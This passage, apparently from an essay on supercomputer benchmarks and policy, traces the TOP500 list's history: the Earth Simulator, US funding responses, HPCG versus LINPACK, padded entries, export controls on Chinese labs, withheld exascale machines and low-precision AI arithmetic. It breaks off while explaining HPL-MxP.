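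The Earth Simulator's lead in climate research was larger than its lead on the list. In *Reasserting U.S. Leadership in Scientific Computation*, the Department of Energy's Office of Science estimated that climate programs ran ten to a hundred times faster on the Earth Simulator than on the office's own computers. The gap probably arose partly because ASCI White did classified weapons work, which left civilian scientists with smaller machines.

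### The American response

The first official response came before the June list, when advisers to the Department of Energy held an "Earth Simulator Rapid Response Meeting" on 15 and 16 May 2002. Two weeks later, the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (2002) reported on the meeting and asked for about $150 million a year in new money. The committee wrote that the machine was no surprise, since Japan had worked on it steadily for years, and that the Earth Simulator's advantage on real scientific programs was genuine. The LINPACK result had been public since April, but the committee based its case on the science.

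Government Executive's *Scientists seek revamped federal supercomputing effort* (2002) quoted the head of Cray, an American maker of vector machines that stood to gain from more investment, on the fear that technology leadership "could go overseas" without it. Dongarra was more sceptical in his October talk, and asked on one slide whether the department had simply relabelled SciDAC, an existing programme for scientific software, as its response to the Earth Simulator. SciDAC then received about $60 million a year, although its planners had asked for $250 million. Dongarra also pointed out that a presidential committee had recommended a plan for reaching a petaFLOP/s by 2010, and that no agency had taken it up.

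The White House set up a task force on high-end computing through the president's 2004 budget request, and Route Fifty's *Feds look at the big computer picture* (2003) listed it among several federal responses to the Japanese machine. In July 2003 the House Science Committee held a hearing, *Supercomputing: Is the U.S. on the Right Path?* (2003). The National Science Foundation's summary, *House Science Committee Holds Hearing on U.S. Leadership in Supercomputing* (2003), reported that members were concerned about Japan's first place on the Top500. The chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, said the country was "not at a point of crisis", because Americans still made and used most of the world's supercomputers.

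A year later, a bill required agencies to give American researchers access to computers "among the most advanced in the world". The House Committee on Science, in *High-Performance Computing Revitalization Act of 2004* (2004), explained that this meant machines among the top few on standard tests such as LINPACK, the test used for the ranking, and also on the programs that scientists actually run. Such a goal has to be met again every few years. The Congressional Budget Office assumed that each machine would cost about $100 million and need replacing after three or four years, and estimated that the bill would cost $200 million up to 2009.

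In November 2004, Congress passed a different, narrower bill that provided $165 million over three years for supercomputing at the Department of Energy (Mark 2004, *Congress OKs Funding U.S. Supercomputers*). That is $55 million a year, about a third of what the advisers had requested in 2002. Federal agencies had budgeted $863 million for research and development in high-performance computing in fiscal year 2003 alone, excluding the cost of many of the machines.

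An American machine was already back in first place by the time the bill passed. BlueGene/L, which IBM was building for Livermore, reached 70.72 teraFLOP/s on the November 2004 list. ASCI White, Livermore's earlier leader, came from a weapons simulation programme that had supplied the fastest American computers since 1997. In October 2002 Dongarra had expected the Earth Simulator to lead only until that programme delivered a machine of 60 to 100 teraFLOP/s. The United States would almost certainly have retaken first place without the new law.

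The stronger case for an effect concerns civilian science. In 2004 the budget office noted that American civilian researchers had no computer of the top class. Five years later Jaguar, an open-research machine at the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge laboratory, led the Top500. In *Current State of HPC in the United States*, Horst Simon (2010) credited the strong American position to the task force and a National Research Council report. Simon was a laboratory manager and an editor of the Top500, so he was not neutral. The budget office had also expected the department to build one such machine under its existing plans. The Earth Simulator probably brought forward and enlarged a programme that many scientists already wanted, but the records do not show by how much.

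The National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005) judged that the United States was still a leader and an innovator in supercomputing. It argued that the government should pay for specialised supercomputers because its agencies needed them and the commercial market would not produce them. Neither conclusion depended on the ranking.

### Tianhe-1A and the "Sputnik moment"

In November 2010 Tianhe-1A, in Tianjin, became the first Chinese machine to lead the list. It reached 2.57 petaFLOP/s, compared with 1.76 for Jaguar. The United States still had 275 of the 500 systems and China 42, up from 24 in June, according to eWeek's *Supercomputer Battle Between U.S., China Heats Up*.

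This time the president responded. Speaking at a community college in North Carolina that December, Obama (2010) said that China had the world's fastest trains and its fastest supercomputer, and that "our generation's Sputnik moment is back". He called for spending on education, innovation and infrastructure, not for a faster computer, and said the government was directing much of its research towards clean energy. He mentioned the Chinese computer again in his State of the Union address in January 2011. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the budget he promised there would cover biomedical research, information technology and "especially clean energy technology".

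In a report published the same month, Obama's own scientific advisers warned against racing for first place. They called LINPACK a "one-dimensional benchmark" and argued that an arms race over it could take money from basic research into new kinds of computer, according to IT World Canada's *Supercomputing 'arms race' could prove costly*. Dongarra told the magazine that he agreed. David Shaw, one of the advisers, said at the launch that competing for the top spot was "very expensive and may not be a good use of funds" (insideHPC's *PCAST Report Supercomputing Arms Race May Be the Wrong Path Forward* (2010)).

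Supporters of more spending did use the Chinese result. In Argonne National Laboratory's *Why America Must Win Supercomputing Race*, the laboratory's director cited it to argue for exascale computers, which would reach at least one exaFLOP/s. He wrote that a plan for them already existed. The Department of Energy had made exascale computing a goal before Tianhe-1A appeared.

American funding did not follow quickly. In June 2012 an assessment led by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI 2012) found that American investment was still the largest but was stagnant or declining relative to other countries'. In 2013, after a second Chinese machine, Tianhe-2, took first place with 33.86 petaFLOP/s, insideHPC (2013) quoted American specialists who complained that no senior official would fight for exascale funding.

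President Obama launched a national supercomputing initiative in 2015, and The Diplomat's *US to Challenge China for World's Fastest Supercomputer* (2015) presented it as an answer to Tianhe-2. The initiative's official aims, listed in NITRD's *NSCI Strategic Plan* (2016), included data analysis and new kinds of hardware as well as exascale computing. It came nearly five years after Tianhe-1A, so it is hard to attribute to that machine. Officials readily cited the ranking, but it influenced their spending much less.

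### Why a high score needs so little memory speed

The ranking had a more direct influence on the design of machines, because the matrix multiplications that dominate a LINPACK run seldom need new numbers from main memory. Multiplying two blocks of b rows and b columns takes about 2b^3 operations on only 3b^2 numbers, counting the block that receives the result. For b = 1,000, that is 2 billion operations on 3 million numbers, or nearly 700 per number. The processor can hold the blocks in cache, a small, fast memory on the chip, so it seldom waits for the much slower main memory.

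Many scientific programs cannot reuse numbers like this. A weather model, for instance, updates each cell of the atmosphere from its neighbours and moves on, so it performs only a few operations on each number it fetches. The speed of main memory then limits the program, and extra arithmetic units go unused.

Dongarra's 2002 talk contains enough figures to show the size of the effect. Each Earth Simulator processor could perform 8 billion operations a second and fetch 4 billion numbers a second from memory. A group of 16 IBM Power4 processors could perform 83 billion operations a second, but together they could fetch only 1.5 billion numbers. A program that needs one new number for every operation can therefore reach at most the following share of peak speed:

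Earth Simulator: 4 ÷ 8 = 50%

IBM Power4: 1.5 ÷ 83.2 ≈ 1.8%

Real programs usually reuse some numbers, so they do better than the second figure. According to the staff briefing for the 2003 hearing, typical scientific programs reached 5 to 10% of peak on American supercomputers and 30 to 50% on the Earth Simulator. On LINPACK the difference nearly disappears, because both designs can keep their arithmetic units busy.

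The test also depends little on the other expensive parts of a supercomputer. The largest runs need little network traffic per operation, and storage hardly affects the score because the program generates its matrix in memory. A buyer who wants a high rank on a fixed budget should therefore spend it on arithmetic speed and buy only as much memory speed, network and storage as the test requires.

Two well-placed people have said that buyers let the ranking influence their choices. John Gustafson, a computer scientist known for a law about parallel computing, told Giordani (*How to Measure a Supercomputer's Speed?*) that procurement staff often know better but have "little choice", because governments want a prominent place in the ranking. Steve Scott, then Cray's chief technology officer, told a 2018 panel that the list had "caused some bad behavior" and that people had made decisions to get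 a higher rank (Trader (2018), in *HPC Under the Covers*). Both men are insiders who may have their own designs to promote, and neither named a machine that a buyer had made worse to get a higher rank.

On the same panel, Thomas Schulthess, who directed the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, compared its supercomputer, Piz Daint, with TaihuLight, the Chinese machine that led the list in 2016 and 2017. TaihuLight had about five times Piz Daint's speed in FLOP/s, but Schulthess said Piz Daint was two to three times faster on a standard test for weather and climate programs. TaihuLight thus delivered between a tenth and a fifteenth as much climate simulation per FLOP/s. Schulthess was comparing his own machine with a rival's on one kind of program, and the result does not show that TaihuLight's designers were aiming at the ranking.

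### Accelerators on the list

Accelerators intensified the argument because they add a lot of computing speed for their price and power consumption. Roadrunner, an IBM machine at Los Alamos, paired ordinary processors with an advanced version of the chip in Sony's PlayStation 3. In June 2008 it became the first computer to exceed one petaFLOP/s on LINPACK, and it was also among the most energy-efficient on the list. Tianhe-1A used 7,168 Nvidia graphics processors. Titan, at Oak Ridge, had an Nvidia graphics processor in each of its 18,688 nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine) when it took first place in November 2012 at 17.6 petaFLOP/s.

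Thom Dunning, the director of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, argued in a 2011 article, *The "most powerful computer in the world"*, that accelerators inflated the scores. He wrote that nearly 80% of Tianhe-1A's performance came from its graphics processors, and that few scientific programs could make full use of them. He expected Jaguar, in second place, to beat it by a wide margin on most scientific work. At the time, most scientific programs had been written for ordinary processors.

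Dunning did not reject graphics processors. His own centre was about to install its second system with them, and he described the work under way at Oak Ridge to adapt programs for Titan. That work succeeded, and in June 2026 eight of the ten fastest machines on HPCG, the companion test that stresses memory, used accelerators. Dunning was probably right about what a 2010 ranking meant to a scientist at the time. But the high scores were also an early sign of where supercomputers were heading, and people who dismissed them as a trick would have been wrong within a decade.

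A proxy can therefore look inflated for years while software catches up with the hardware. The Earth Simulator, by contrast, had excellent results on both the benchmark and real programs, but few later leaders used its type of processor.

### Blue Waters and the refusal to take part

NCSA ran the Blue Waters supercomputer for the National Science Foundation. Dunning had predicted in 2011 that it would be the world's most powerful computer for a broad range of science, while admitting that it might not come first on the TOP500. When the machine was ready in 2012, the centre did not submit it to the list. The deputy project director, William Kramer, explained why that November in a column, *Top problems with the TOP500* (Kramer, 2012), which made four criticisms and proposed a remedy for each.

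- The test covers only dense systems of equations and shows little about other methods that scientists use. He proposed a composite score from a varied set of complete scientific programs, such as the one his centre used for Blue Waters.
- A machine's rank has no connection with whether anyone can use it. Some sites submitted results from computers still under assembly at the factory, months before scientists got access. He wanted the list to admit only machines that their owners had accepted and put into full service.
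- The ranking encourages poor purchases, in which sites give up memory and storage to gain peak speed. He wanted each entry to state the size and speed of the memory and storage, so that readers could judge the balance.
- The list largely measures how much money a site had. He wanted every entry to include a cost, even if only an estimate, as the reports on the rival NAS benchmarks had once required.

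Kramer illustrated the third criticism with his own machine, Blue Waters. He wrote that for the same money the centre could have given it three to four times the peak speed by using only nodes with graphics processors and buying very little memory and extremely little storage. That machine would almost certainly have topped the list for some time, but it would have been very hard to program and many scientific teams could not have used it.

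Nobody built the alternative machine, so the figure is an estimate by a manager defending his own choices, but it is plausible. Dunning had planned for a peak of at least 10 petaFLOP/s. That plan was for an earlier IBM design, and the centre later bought a Cray machine instead. Three to four times that peak would have exceeded the 27 petaFLOP/s of Titan, which led the list that month. This is also the best-documented case of a site passing up a higher rank to get a more useful computer, and it shows that a site could resist the incentive.

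The list's history supports the second criticism. BlueGene/L took first place in November 2004 as a test version at IBM's plant in Rochester, Minnesota, before IBM moved it to Livermore. The fourth criticism has some merit, but prices would be hard to verify when governments keep contracts secret, and cost estimates would be open to dispute.

The National Science Foundation approved the refusal, which did not start a general boycott. Kramer pointed out that many government and industrial sites already stayed off the list without saying so. Classified machines, such as those of the National Security Agency, had always been missing. Later, the absence of new Chinese machines reduced the list's coverage more than any protest over the test did.

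### HPCG, a second test from the same author

Dongarra had been trying to supplement LINPACK for years. In 2004 he was finishing the HPC Challenge, a set of tests that covered memory and communication as well as arithmetic. He refused to combine its results into one score because he wanted buyers to select the tests that resembled their own work (Hachman 2004, *Alternative Supercomputer Metrics Sought*). By 2011 Dunning was calling the HPC Challenge underused. He thought this was partly because LINPACK's single number made it easy to name a winner, while there was no agreed way to turn many results into a ranking.

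In 2013 Dongarra and Michael Heroux of Sandia National Laboratories proposed the High Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG) test, which gives a single number. Route Fifty quoted Dongarra as saying that LINPACK's relevance as a proxy for real programs "has become very low".

HPCG also solves a system of linear equations, but a sparse one, in which nearly every entry of the matrix is zero. The equations describe a three-dimensional grid of points, like those used to simulate heat or fluid flow. Each point has one equation, which involves only that point and its immediate neighbours, so each row of the matrix has at most 27 nonzero entries, even if the grid has billions of points.

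Instead of eliminating unknowns, the program starts with a guess for x, calculates how far Ax is from b, uses the error to choose a direction in which to correct the guess, and repeats. Each round consists mainly of three kinds of work:

1. The program multiplies the sparse matrix by a column of numbers. It fetches each nonzero entry, uses it for one multiplication and one addition, and goes on to the next.
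2. It solves a rough version of the system to improve the next correction. Many of these steps depend on the results of earlier ones, which makes them hard to run in parallel.
3. It adds up a few totals across the entire machine, so every processor has to wait for the slowest.

An entry takes 8 bytes, and the program usually needs another 4 to record its position. Each entry is used in two operations, so the program must move at least 6 bytes from memory per operation, not counting the column of numbers. The Earth Simulator's processors could fetch 4 bytes per operation at peak speed, and the IBM Power4 group about 0.14. Machines therefore reach only a small fraction of their HPL speed on HPCG, as the June 2026 results in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) show.

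| Machine | Top500 rank | HPL (petaFLOP/s) | HPCG (petaFLOP/s) | HPCG as share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 1 | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan (US) | 2 | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Frontier (US) | 3 | 1,353 | 14.1 | 1.0% |
| Aurora (US) | 4 | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 9 | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |
| CHIE-4 (Japan) | 21 | 135 | 3.8 | 2.8% |

Fugaku, which dates from 2020 and has no accelerators, is ninth on the Top500 and third on HPCG. LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku on HPL but only 1.4 times as fast on HPCG. Accelerators do not always come with a low ratio of HPCG to HPL performance. The ratio is 2.8% for CHIE-4, a machine owned by the Japanese company SoftBank that uses Nvidia's B200 chips.

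At the top, however, LineShine, El Capitan and Frontier come in the same order on both tests, and each runs HPCG at about 1% of its HPL speed. Ranking by HPCG would have changed some places further down but not the winner, which may be one reason HPCG attracts less attention.

There are more important reasons why HPCG did not displace HPL. It was proposed as a companion, not a replacement, and TOP500 publishes the results next to the main ranking. Sites also have little to gain from submitting results, because a government that has spent hundreds of millions on a computer would rather announce 2,198 petaFLOP/s on HPL than 22 on HPCG. Participation is voluntary, and JUPITER Booster, one of Europe's largest machines, had not submitted a result by June 2026.

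HPCG is also a proxy. Kramer called it an important step forward but insufficient, because it was not a real application and nobody had shown that its scores rose in proportion to the performance of real ones. With a proportional test, a machine that scored 20% higher would also run real programs about 20% faster. He thought only a composite of seven to twelve tests could achieve that. LINPACK and HPCG are better understood as upper and lower limits, with most scientific programs somewhere between them.

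### The case for keeping the old test

The best defence of LINPACK is the record it has built up. David Bailey of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory told Hachman in 2004 that the data was "invaluable" because it showed trends and changes in technology. Scott made the same point in 2018 in reply to Schulthess, who had proposed measuring how many years of climate a machine could simulate in a day. As a scientist, Scott agreed with him completely, but he said that in practice the list could only add other tests beside LINPACK, because changing its test would invalidate the historical record.

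Gustafson suggested that another test, the fast Fourier transform, might also have a long record. This method for breaking a signal into its frequencies depends heavily on communication, and published timings go back to the 1960s. Somebody would first have to collect and reconcile those timings, which is a lot of work for no immediate reward. The SPEC benchmarks have a fixed size and began on single-processor workstations, and Giordani notes that they could not support one continuous series over two decades of growth. LINPACK can support one because its problem grows with the machine.

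The test has practical uses too. Walt Brooks, who oversaw a large NASA cluster called Columbia, told Hachman that LINPACK was a "great diagnostic tool" and that his team had used it to check the network connections between nodes. David Barkai, who worked for Intel, called it a tool for marketing people who like simple messages, but added that a simple message can also persuade an agency to fund a machine.

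A long record matters more to historians of computing than to a regulator, who mainly needs to compare this year's AI developers with one another and with a legal limit. A legislature that replaced training compute with a better measure would lose some continuity, but not 33 years of data. It would, however, face the other difficulty that Dongarra met, that several measures describe a system better than one number does but give no obvious place to draw a line.

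At the 2018 panel, Steve Conway of the market research firm Hyperion Research suggested putting a warning on the Top500, like the one on a cigarette packet, as a simpler remedy than a new benchmark. He valued the list as a census of large computers and objected only to its use for predicting how a machine would perform on other programs.

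## Padded entries and missing machines, 2015 to 2023

Participation in the Top500, which Steve Conway called a census, is voluntary. Sites and manufacturers submit their own results, and a full LINPACK run takes computer time and skilled staff that many owners would rather use for something else. *Top500* (2017), from Edinburgh University's supercomputing centre, EPCC, points out that companies often never run the test. An entry is good evidence that a machine exists and of how fast it is, but a missing entry means very little, as Blue Waters showed. Any country's or manufacturer's share of the list therefore depends on who chose to submit.

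American internet companies were the largest absentees from the list in the 2010s. The Next Platform, a trade publication, estimated in November 2017 that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon could divide their servers into more than 500 clusters of about 15 petaFLOP/s each, pushing everything below sixth place off the list. The estimate relied on guesses about how many servers they had, but even if it was ten times too high, the four companies could have taken about 50 places near the top.

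### One test run, many entries

Some commercial clusters reached the list, mostly because their manufacturers wanted them there. Server makers asked business customers to run LINPACK on all or part of their clusters, according to The Next Platform. The customers were often telecom companies or web hosts that did no scientific computing and had little use for the score. The manufacturers could then advertise how many of the 500 fastest supercomputers they had built.

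A manufacturer could also get several entries from one test or one sale. If it had sold ten identical clusters, it could run LINPACK on one and submit the result for all ten. It could divide one large installation into parts that were each fast enough for the list, and enter each part as a separate machine.

In a typical case from the June 2013 list, two IBM clusters at an anonymous Chinese company, "Internet Service (B)", ranked 448th and 449th, each with 18,224 cores, 102.69 teraFLOP/s and 436 kilowatts (TOP500, 2013). Ordinary Gigabit Ethernet linked their servers, and they reached only 27% of their theoretical peak. Slow links between servers lower a machine's LINPACK score, but a cluster with enough processors could still make the list.

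In *Distortions, Trends and Quirks in the June 2018 TOP500 List*, published on the Top500's own website, Jones (2018) found that 124 of the 500 entries were identical copies of others. Lenovo, a Chinese manufacturer, had submitted 56 of these. Without the copies, its total would fall from 117 to 61 and it would lose first place among manufacturers to the American firm HPE, which had 62. Jones also counted 283 anonymous entries, about 238 of them from cloud, web-hosting and IT service companies.

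Jones did not entirely object to the copies, since a list meant to track which products sell arguably needs an entry for every machine sold. Copies are a bigger problem for readers who want to know how countries or computing centres are progressing. The list's users wanted both kinds of information, and its rules had never given either priority.

ServeTheHome judged in *Top500 November 2018 Our New Systems Analysis and What Must Stop* (2018) that 52 of Lenovo's 69 new entries on that list were ordinary hosting or service-provider clusters. In June 2019, Lenovo supplied half of the 94 new systems, including 31 that used the same three-year-old Intel processor and the same type of network (ServeTheHome, *Top500 June 2019 Our New Systems Analysis*, 2019).

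The clearest case of splitting came in June 2023, when Lenovo entered parts of a single software company's installation as 19 of the list's 44 new systems. According to ServeTheHome's *June 2023 Top500 Grasping with Relevance at ISC 2023* (2023), one entry for each type of processor would have left 27 new systems.

A developer near a training-compute threshold could have the opposite reason to split, presenting one large training effort as several small ones to keep each total below it.

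### The list of November 2017

In November 2017 China had 202 systems on the list, up from 160 in June, and the United States had 143, down from 169. These counts were a record high for China and a record low for the United States. China also had 35.4% of the list's total performance, against 29.6% for the United States, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2017).

The Next Platform called it "utterly ridiculous" to conclude that the United States had less computing power. It complained that telecom and service-provider clusters, which mostly ran network software, had pushed many real scientific machines off the list.

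The last machine on the new list had ranked 370th in June, so about 130 had dropped out, in line with the previous four years. The complaint was about what replaced them. Gilad Shainer, a marketing executive at the network manufacturer Mellanox, went through the new entries for The Next Platform's *The TOP500 is Dead, Long Live The TOP500* and found only 38 that he considered scientific or technical machines. By that count, roughly 70% of the newcomers were something else, including 19 clusters that one manufacturer had installed at one Chinese internet company.

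Shainer had a commercial interest because Mellanox sold InfiniBand, a fast type of network common in scientific computers, whose share of the list had just fallen. Mellanox had also supplied the Ethernet equipment in those 19 clusters. By his own figures, machines outside scientific and technical computing already made up about 40% of the list in 2007, then 30% in 2015 and more than 45% in November 2017.

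The performance figures support part of the complaint. The top two machines, TaihuLight and Tianhe-2, were real supercomputers and together accounted for 15% of the list's total speed. The other 200 Chinese systems averaged about 0.86 petaFLOP/s, about half the American average of 1.75. Inspur, a Chinese server maker, rose from 20 entries to 56, a gain nearly as large as China's total gain. EPCC suggested that Chinese owners might have been encouraged more than owners elsewhere to submit their commercial machines, and saw nothing improper in that.

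China's lead at the top of the list was therefore real, but its lead in the number of systems mostly reflected who had run the test. Padding also distorted the list's long-term trends. The Next Platform noted that the extra clusters kept total performance closer to its historical growth curve than scientific machines alone would have.

### The organisers' position

The Top500's editors knew about the padding and tolerated most of it. One of them, Erich Strohmaier, told reporters in June 2018 that the editors knew "reasonably well" who was using the anonymous machines. He said it was harder to find out whether a machine's configuration matched its submission.

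By then the editors had frozen configurations, so a system entered in parts has to remain in parts. Trader reports that some submitters had divided a cluster into small parts to get more entries, then recombined them into a larger machine when the parts became too slow for the list. Splitting itself is still allowed. Trader found duplicates going back to at least 2010 and concluded that Lenovo had not invented the practice or, as far as was known, broken any rule.

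The written rules have loopholes that admit these clusters. TOP500's current call for entries restricts the list to "general purpose" systems, but it defines these as systems that can solve a range of scientific problems, which a web-hosting cluster can do even if nobody uses it that way. The ban on machines built mainly for a high ranking does not exclude these clusters either, because they are built mainly for hosting.

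Another rule limits the machines at a manufacturer's own sites, but not those at customers' sites, to 5% of the manufacturer's total performance on the list. R&D World's *Call for Participation in the 46th TOP500 List* (2015) describes the same cap and the same definition of "general purpose", so the years of complaints in between changed neither.

A ban on anonymous entries would have removed much of the padding, but also the oil companies, banks and manufacturers that will not identify their computers. Trader thought the editors could not visit hundreds of sites under confidentiality agreements. By 2023 the editors had another reason for caution, because a stricter list would have looked less relevant. ServeTheHome calculated that without Lenovo's split entries, new machines would take more than nine years to replace the whole list.

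### Export controls on Chinese supercomputing

While Chinese manufacturers were adding entries in the lower half of the list, the United States was restricting the laboratories that had built the machines at the top. In February 2015 the Commerce Department put four Chinese institutions on its Entity List, which requires exporters to obtain a licence before supplying listed organisations with American goods. The four were the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which had built Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) explained that NUDT had used American processors in both machines, which officials believed were helping nuclear weapons work. The government also refused Intel a licence to supply chips for an upgrade of Tianhe-2.

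NUDT upgraded the machine anyway, replacing Intel's accelerators with its own chip, the Matrix-2000 (The Next Platform, 2018). The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, reached 61.4 petaFLOP/s, up from 33.9. The 2015 controls probably hastened China's move to its own accelerators, but NUDT still submitted the result.

In June 2019 the department added the supercomputer maker Sugon, three related chip companies and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belonged to a research institute of the Chinese army, to the Entity List. Officials had reviewed licences for the 2015 institutions case by case, but they would normally refuse them for these five. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) identified Sugon, the Jiangnan institute and NUDT as the three organisations leading China's work on exascale computers. In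 April 2021 the department added seven more organisations, including four supercomputing centres and the chip designers Phytium and Sunway Microelectronics (Federal Register, 2021).

These documents may have given Chinese laboratories reasons to avoid publicity. Both machines named in the 2015 rule had led the Top500, and the 2019 rule cited Sugon's own public statements about its military customers.

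### When the submissions stopped

insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) dates China's withdrawal from the Top500 to 2017, but the lists contradict this. Strohmaier (2018), in *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List*, counted Tianhe-2A among the new systems in the top five in June 2018, when China had 41% of all entries. Sugon's PreE, built on a Chinese version of an AMD processor, entered the top 50 that November. The 2017 date may come from TaihuLight, which was in first place for the last time that November.

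Tianhe-2A was the last new Chinese machine in the top ten until LineShine took first place in June 2026. The lists don't show whether China was withholding new machines in 2019 and 2020 or had none ready. The first clear evidence that it was withholding them is the November 2021 list, which omitted two Chinese exascale computers that the press had reported a few weeks earlier.

Commercial entries from China continued for longer. China still had more systems on the list than any other country in mid-2022, and its total fell only as old machines dropped off. That total was down to 47 by June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500*. The claim that "China stopped submitting" therefore covers two events, since new leading machines disappeared from the list after 2018 while the number of ordinary ones declined more slowly.

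The usual explanation is fear of further American sanctions. In 2022 an anonymous Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of relations with the United States (*China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*). Dongarra suggested the same motive after attending a workshop in Beijing, but Xin's *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries* presents his suggestion as speculation.

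Fear of sanctions is a plausible but incomplete explanation, because the United States had already blacklisted NUDT, the Wuxi centre and the designers of the main chips by the time the two exascale machines became known. If sanctions were the concern, it was probably for suppliers not yet on the Entity List.

### Two exascale machines outside the list

The Next Platform reported in late October 2021 that China had two exascale computers with separate, home-grown designs. They were Tianhe-3, the successor to NUDT's earlier machines, and OceanLight, the successor to TaihuLight. At a conference that November, David Kahaner of the Asian Technology Information Program put Tianhe-3 at about 1.3 exaFLOP/s and OceanLight at about 1.05. The first exascale machine on the Top500, the American Frontier, did not appear until June 2022. If Kahaner's figures are right, China reached exascale before the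 United States, but the Top500 shows the United States as first.

There is good evidence that the machines exist. Chinese researchers won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize for simulating a quantum computer on OceanLight, and reported using more than 41.9 million processor cores. Dongarra told the South China Morning Post in 2022, "We know they exist", and pointed to papers on research done with them (*No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*).

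The evidence for their speed is weaker. The quantum simulation ran at 1.2 exaFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic on OceanLight, which supposedly reached 1.05 exaFLOP/s on LINPACK in 64-bit arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers* asked why the machine did so little better with shorter numbers. A reader replied under the article that real programs usually run much more slowly than LINPACK. Earlier Gordon Bell winners showed a similar gap, so the two figures are compatible.

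The simulation does not confirm the LINPACK figure either. If OceanLight's processors are twice as fast on 32-bit numbers as on 64-bit ones, as LineShine's are, a 32-bit speed of 1.2 exaFLOP/s shows only that the machine's 64-bit peak is at least 0.6 exaFLOP/s. No comparable run has been published for Tianhe-3.

Later claims went further on similar evidence. Dongarra said that a third exascale machine might be running, and in 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that China had computers faster than the fastest American ones, as Asia Financial reported. He is an expert in the field, but he had no submitted results to go on. The 2023 edition of China's own ranking of its 100 fastest computers also left out the exascale machines (Tom's Hardware's *China Publishes Its Own Top 100 Supercomputer List*).

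### What the checks could catch

The list's main faults in these years were inflated counts and withheld entries. Both differ from a false score, where a site reports a speed its machine never reached.

| Fault | Example | What the Top500 can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated count | Lenovo's 19 entries from one site in 2023 | Editors can see it, but the rules permit it |
| Withheld entry | Tianhe-3 and OceanLight | Nothing, since participation is voluntary |
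| False score | No confirmed case among these disputes | Accuracy test, sample checks, power to strike entries |

Copied entries fall between an inflated count and a false score. The speed is probably about right, because the hardware is identical, but nobody measured it on that particular machine. By June 2018, such copies made up about a quarter of the list, even though its founders had insisted on measured speeds.

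A law could do more about withheld entries than about the list's other faults. A regulator can require reporting and punish those who fail to report, which the Top500's editors cannot do. It would still need another way to learn about training runs that nobody reported. The world learned about the Chinese computers because the scientists who used them wanted to publish.

The checks on scores are real but limited. The editors ask the supplier of a sampled entry to put them in touch with the site, so the check on a manufacturer's claim begins with the manufacturer. The published figures also allow some checking on paper. One of Lenovo's anonymous "Hosting Services" clusters from June 2018 has a listed speed of 0.82 petaFLOP/s on a problem of 8,586,432 equations (TOP500). By the standard formula that is 4.2 x 10^20 FLOP, which would have taken

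4.2 x 10^20 FLOP ÷ 8.2 x 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 510,000 seconds, or about six days.

LineShine's run took 4.5 hours. The matrix would also have filled 590 terabytes of memory, or about 410 gigabytes for each of the cluster's 1,440 processors. It is more likely that somebody entered the wrong number of equations than that a web host gave up its servers for a week to run a benchmark. The speed could still be correct, and the entry kept its place at number 389.

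## Low-precision arithmetic and the AI machines missing from the list, 2019 to 2026

The Top500 ranks computers by their speed on 64-bit numbers, but companies train AI models mostly using 16-bit numbers and increasingly 8-bit ones. Until about ten years ago this made little difference, because a machine that was fast at one was usually fast at the other. Chip makers have since devoted much more of their circuitry to 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and a machine's place on the list is now a poor guide to its speed at AI work. Most of the largest AI machines are not on the list.

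### Why AI training needs fewer digits

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts through many small corrections. The software estimates each correction from a small sample of the training data, so the corrections are already inexact, and rounding them adds only a little more error.

Rounding does cause one serious problem, because it can erase small corrections to a model's weights. Near 1, a standard 16-bit number can change only in steps of about 0.001. If the software adds 0.0001 to a weight of 1, the result rounds back to 1, and a thousand such corrections in a row would have no effect. Developers usually solve this by multiplying in 16 bits while keeping a master copy of the weights in 32 bits, where the small corrections add up.

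Low-precision arithmetic needs much less hardware. The area of a circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles. A 64-bit number has 53 binary digits of precision and a standard 16-bit number has 11, so a 64-bit multiplier needs about (53/11)^2, or 23, times the area of a 16-bit one. A 16-bit number also needs a quarter of the memory and takes a quarter of the time to move.

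Nvidia's published figures show that its chip designs shifted toward low-precision arithmetic in 2017. Its P100 chip of 2016 could perform 5.3 teraFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic and 21.2 in 16-bit, a ratio of 4. The V100, released a year later, had special units for multiplying matrices of low-precision numbers. It reached 7.8 teraFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic and 125 in low precision, a ratio of 16. More recently, 64-bit speed has almost stopped rising. Glenn Lockwood, who worked on Microsoft's AI supercomputers and now works for the storage company VAST Data, notes in *SC'25 recap* (2025) that Nvidia's B200 is about as fast on 64-bit numbers as the previous generation of chips.

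### HPL-MxP

In 2019 Dongarra's group at the University of Tennessee introduced HPL-AI, a second version of the LINPACK test for such hardware. They later renamed it HPL-MxP, for "mixed precision". Like the original, it solves a dense system of equations Ax = b to 64-bit accuracy, but it may do most of the arithmetic with lower-precision numbers.

The method starts with a rough answer and repeatedly corrects it. Suppose someone has to solve 3x = 1 and knows 1/3 only to one digit, so the first answer is 0.3. Three times 0.3 is 0.9, which is 0.1 short, so the correction is 0.3 x 0.1 = 0.03 and the new answer is 0.33. The next round gives 0.333. Each round adds a correct digit because the shortfall is calculated exactly, even though the value used for 1/3 stays at 0.3.

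HPL-MxP does the same with matrices:

1. The program rounds A to low precision and factors it by elimination, as HPL does. This takes about (2/3)N^3 operations, nearly all of them on short numbers.
2. It uses the rough factors to find a first answer x.
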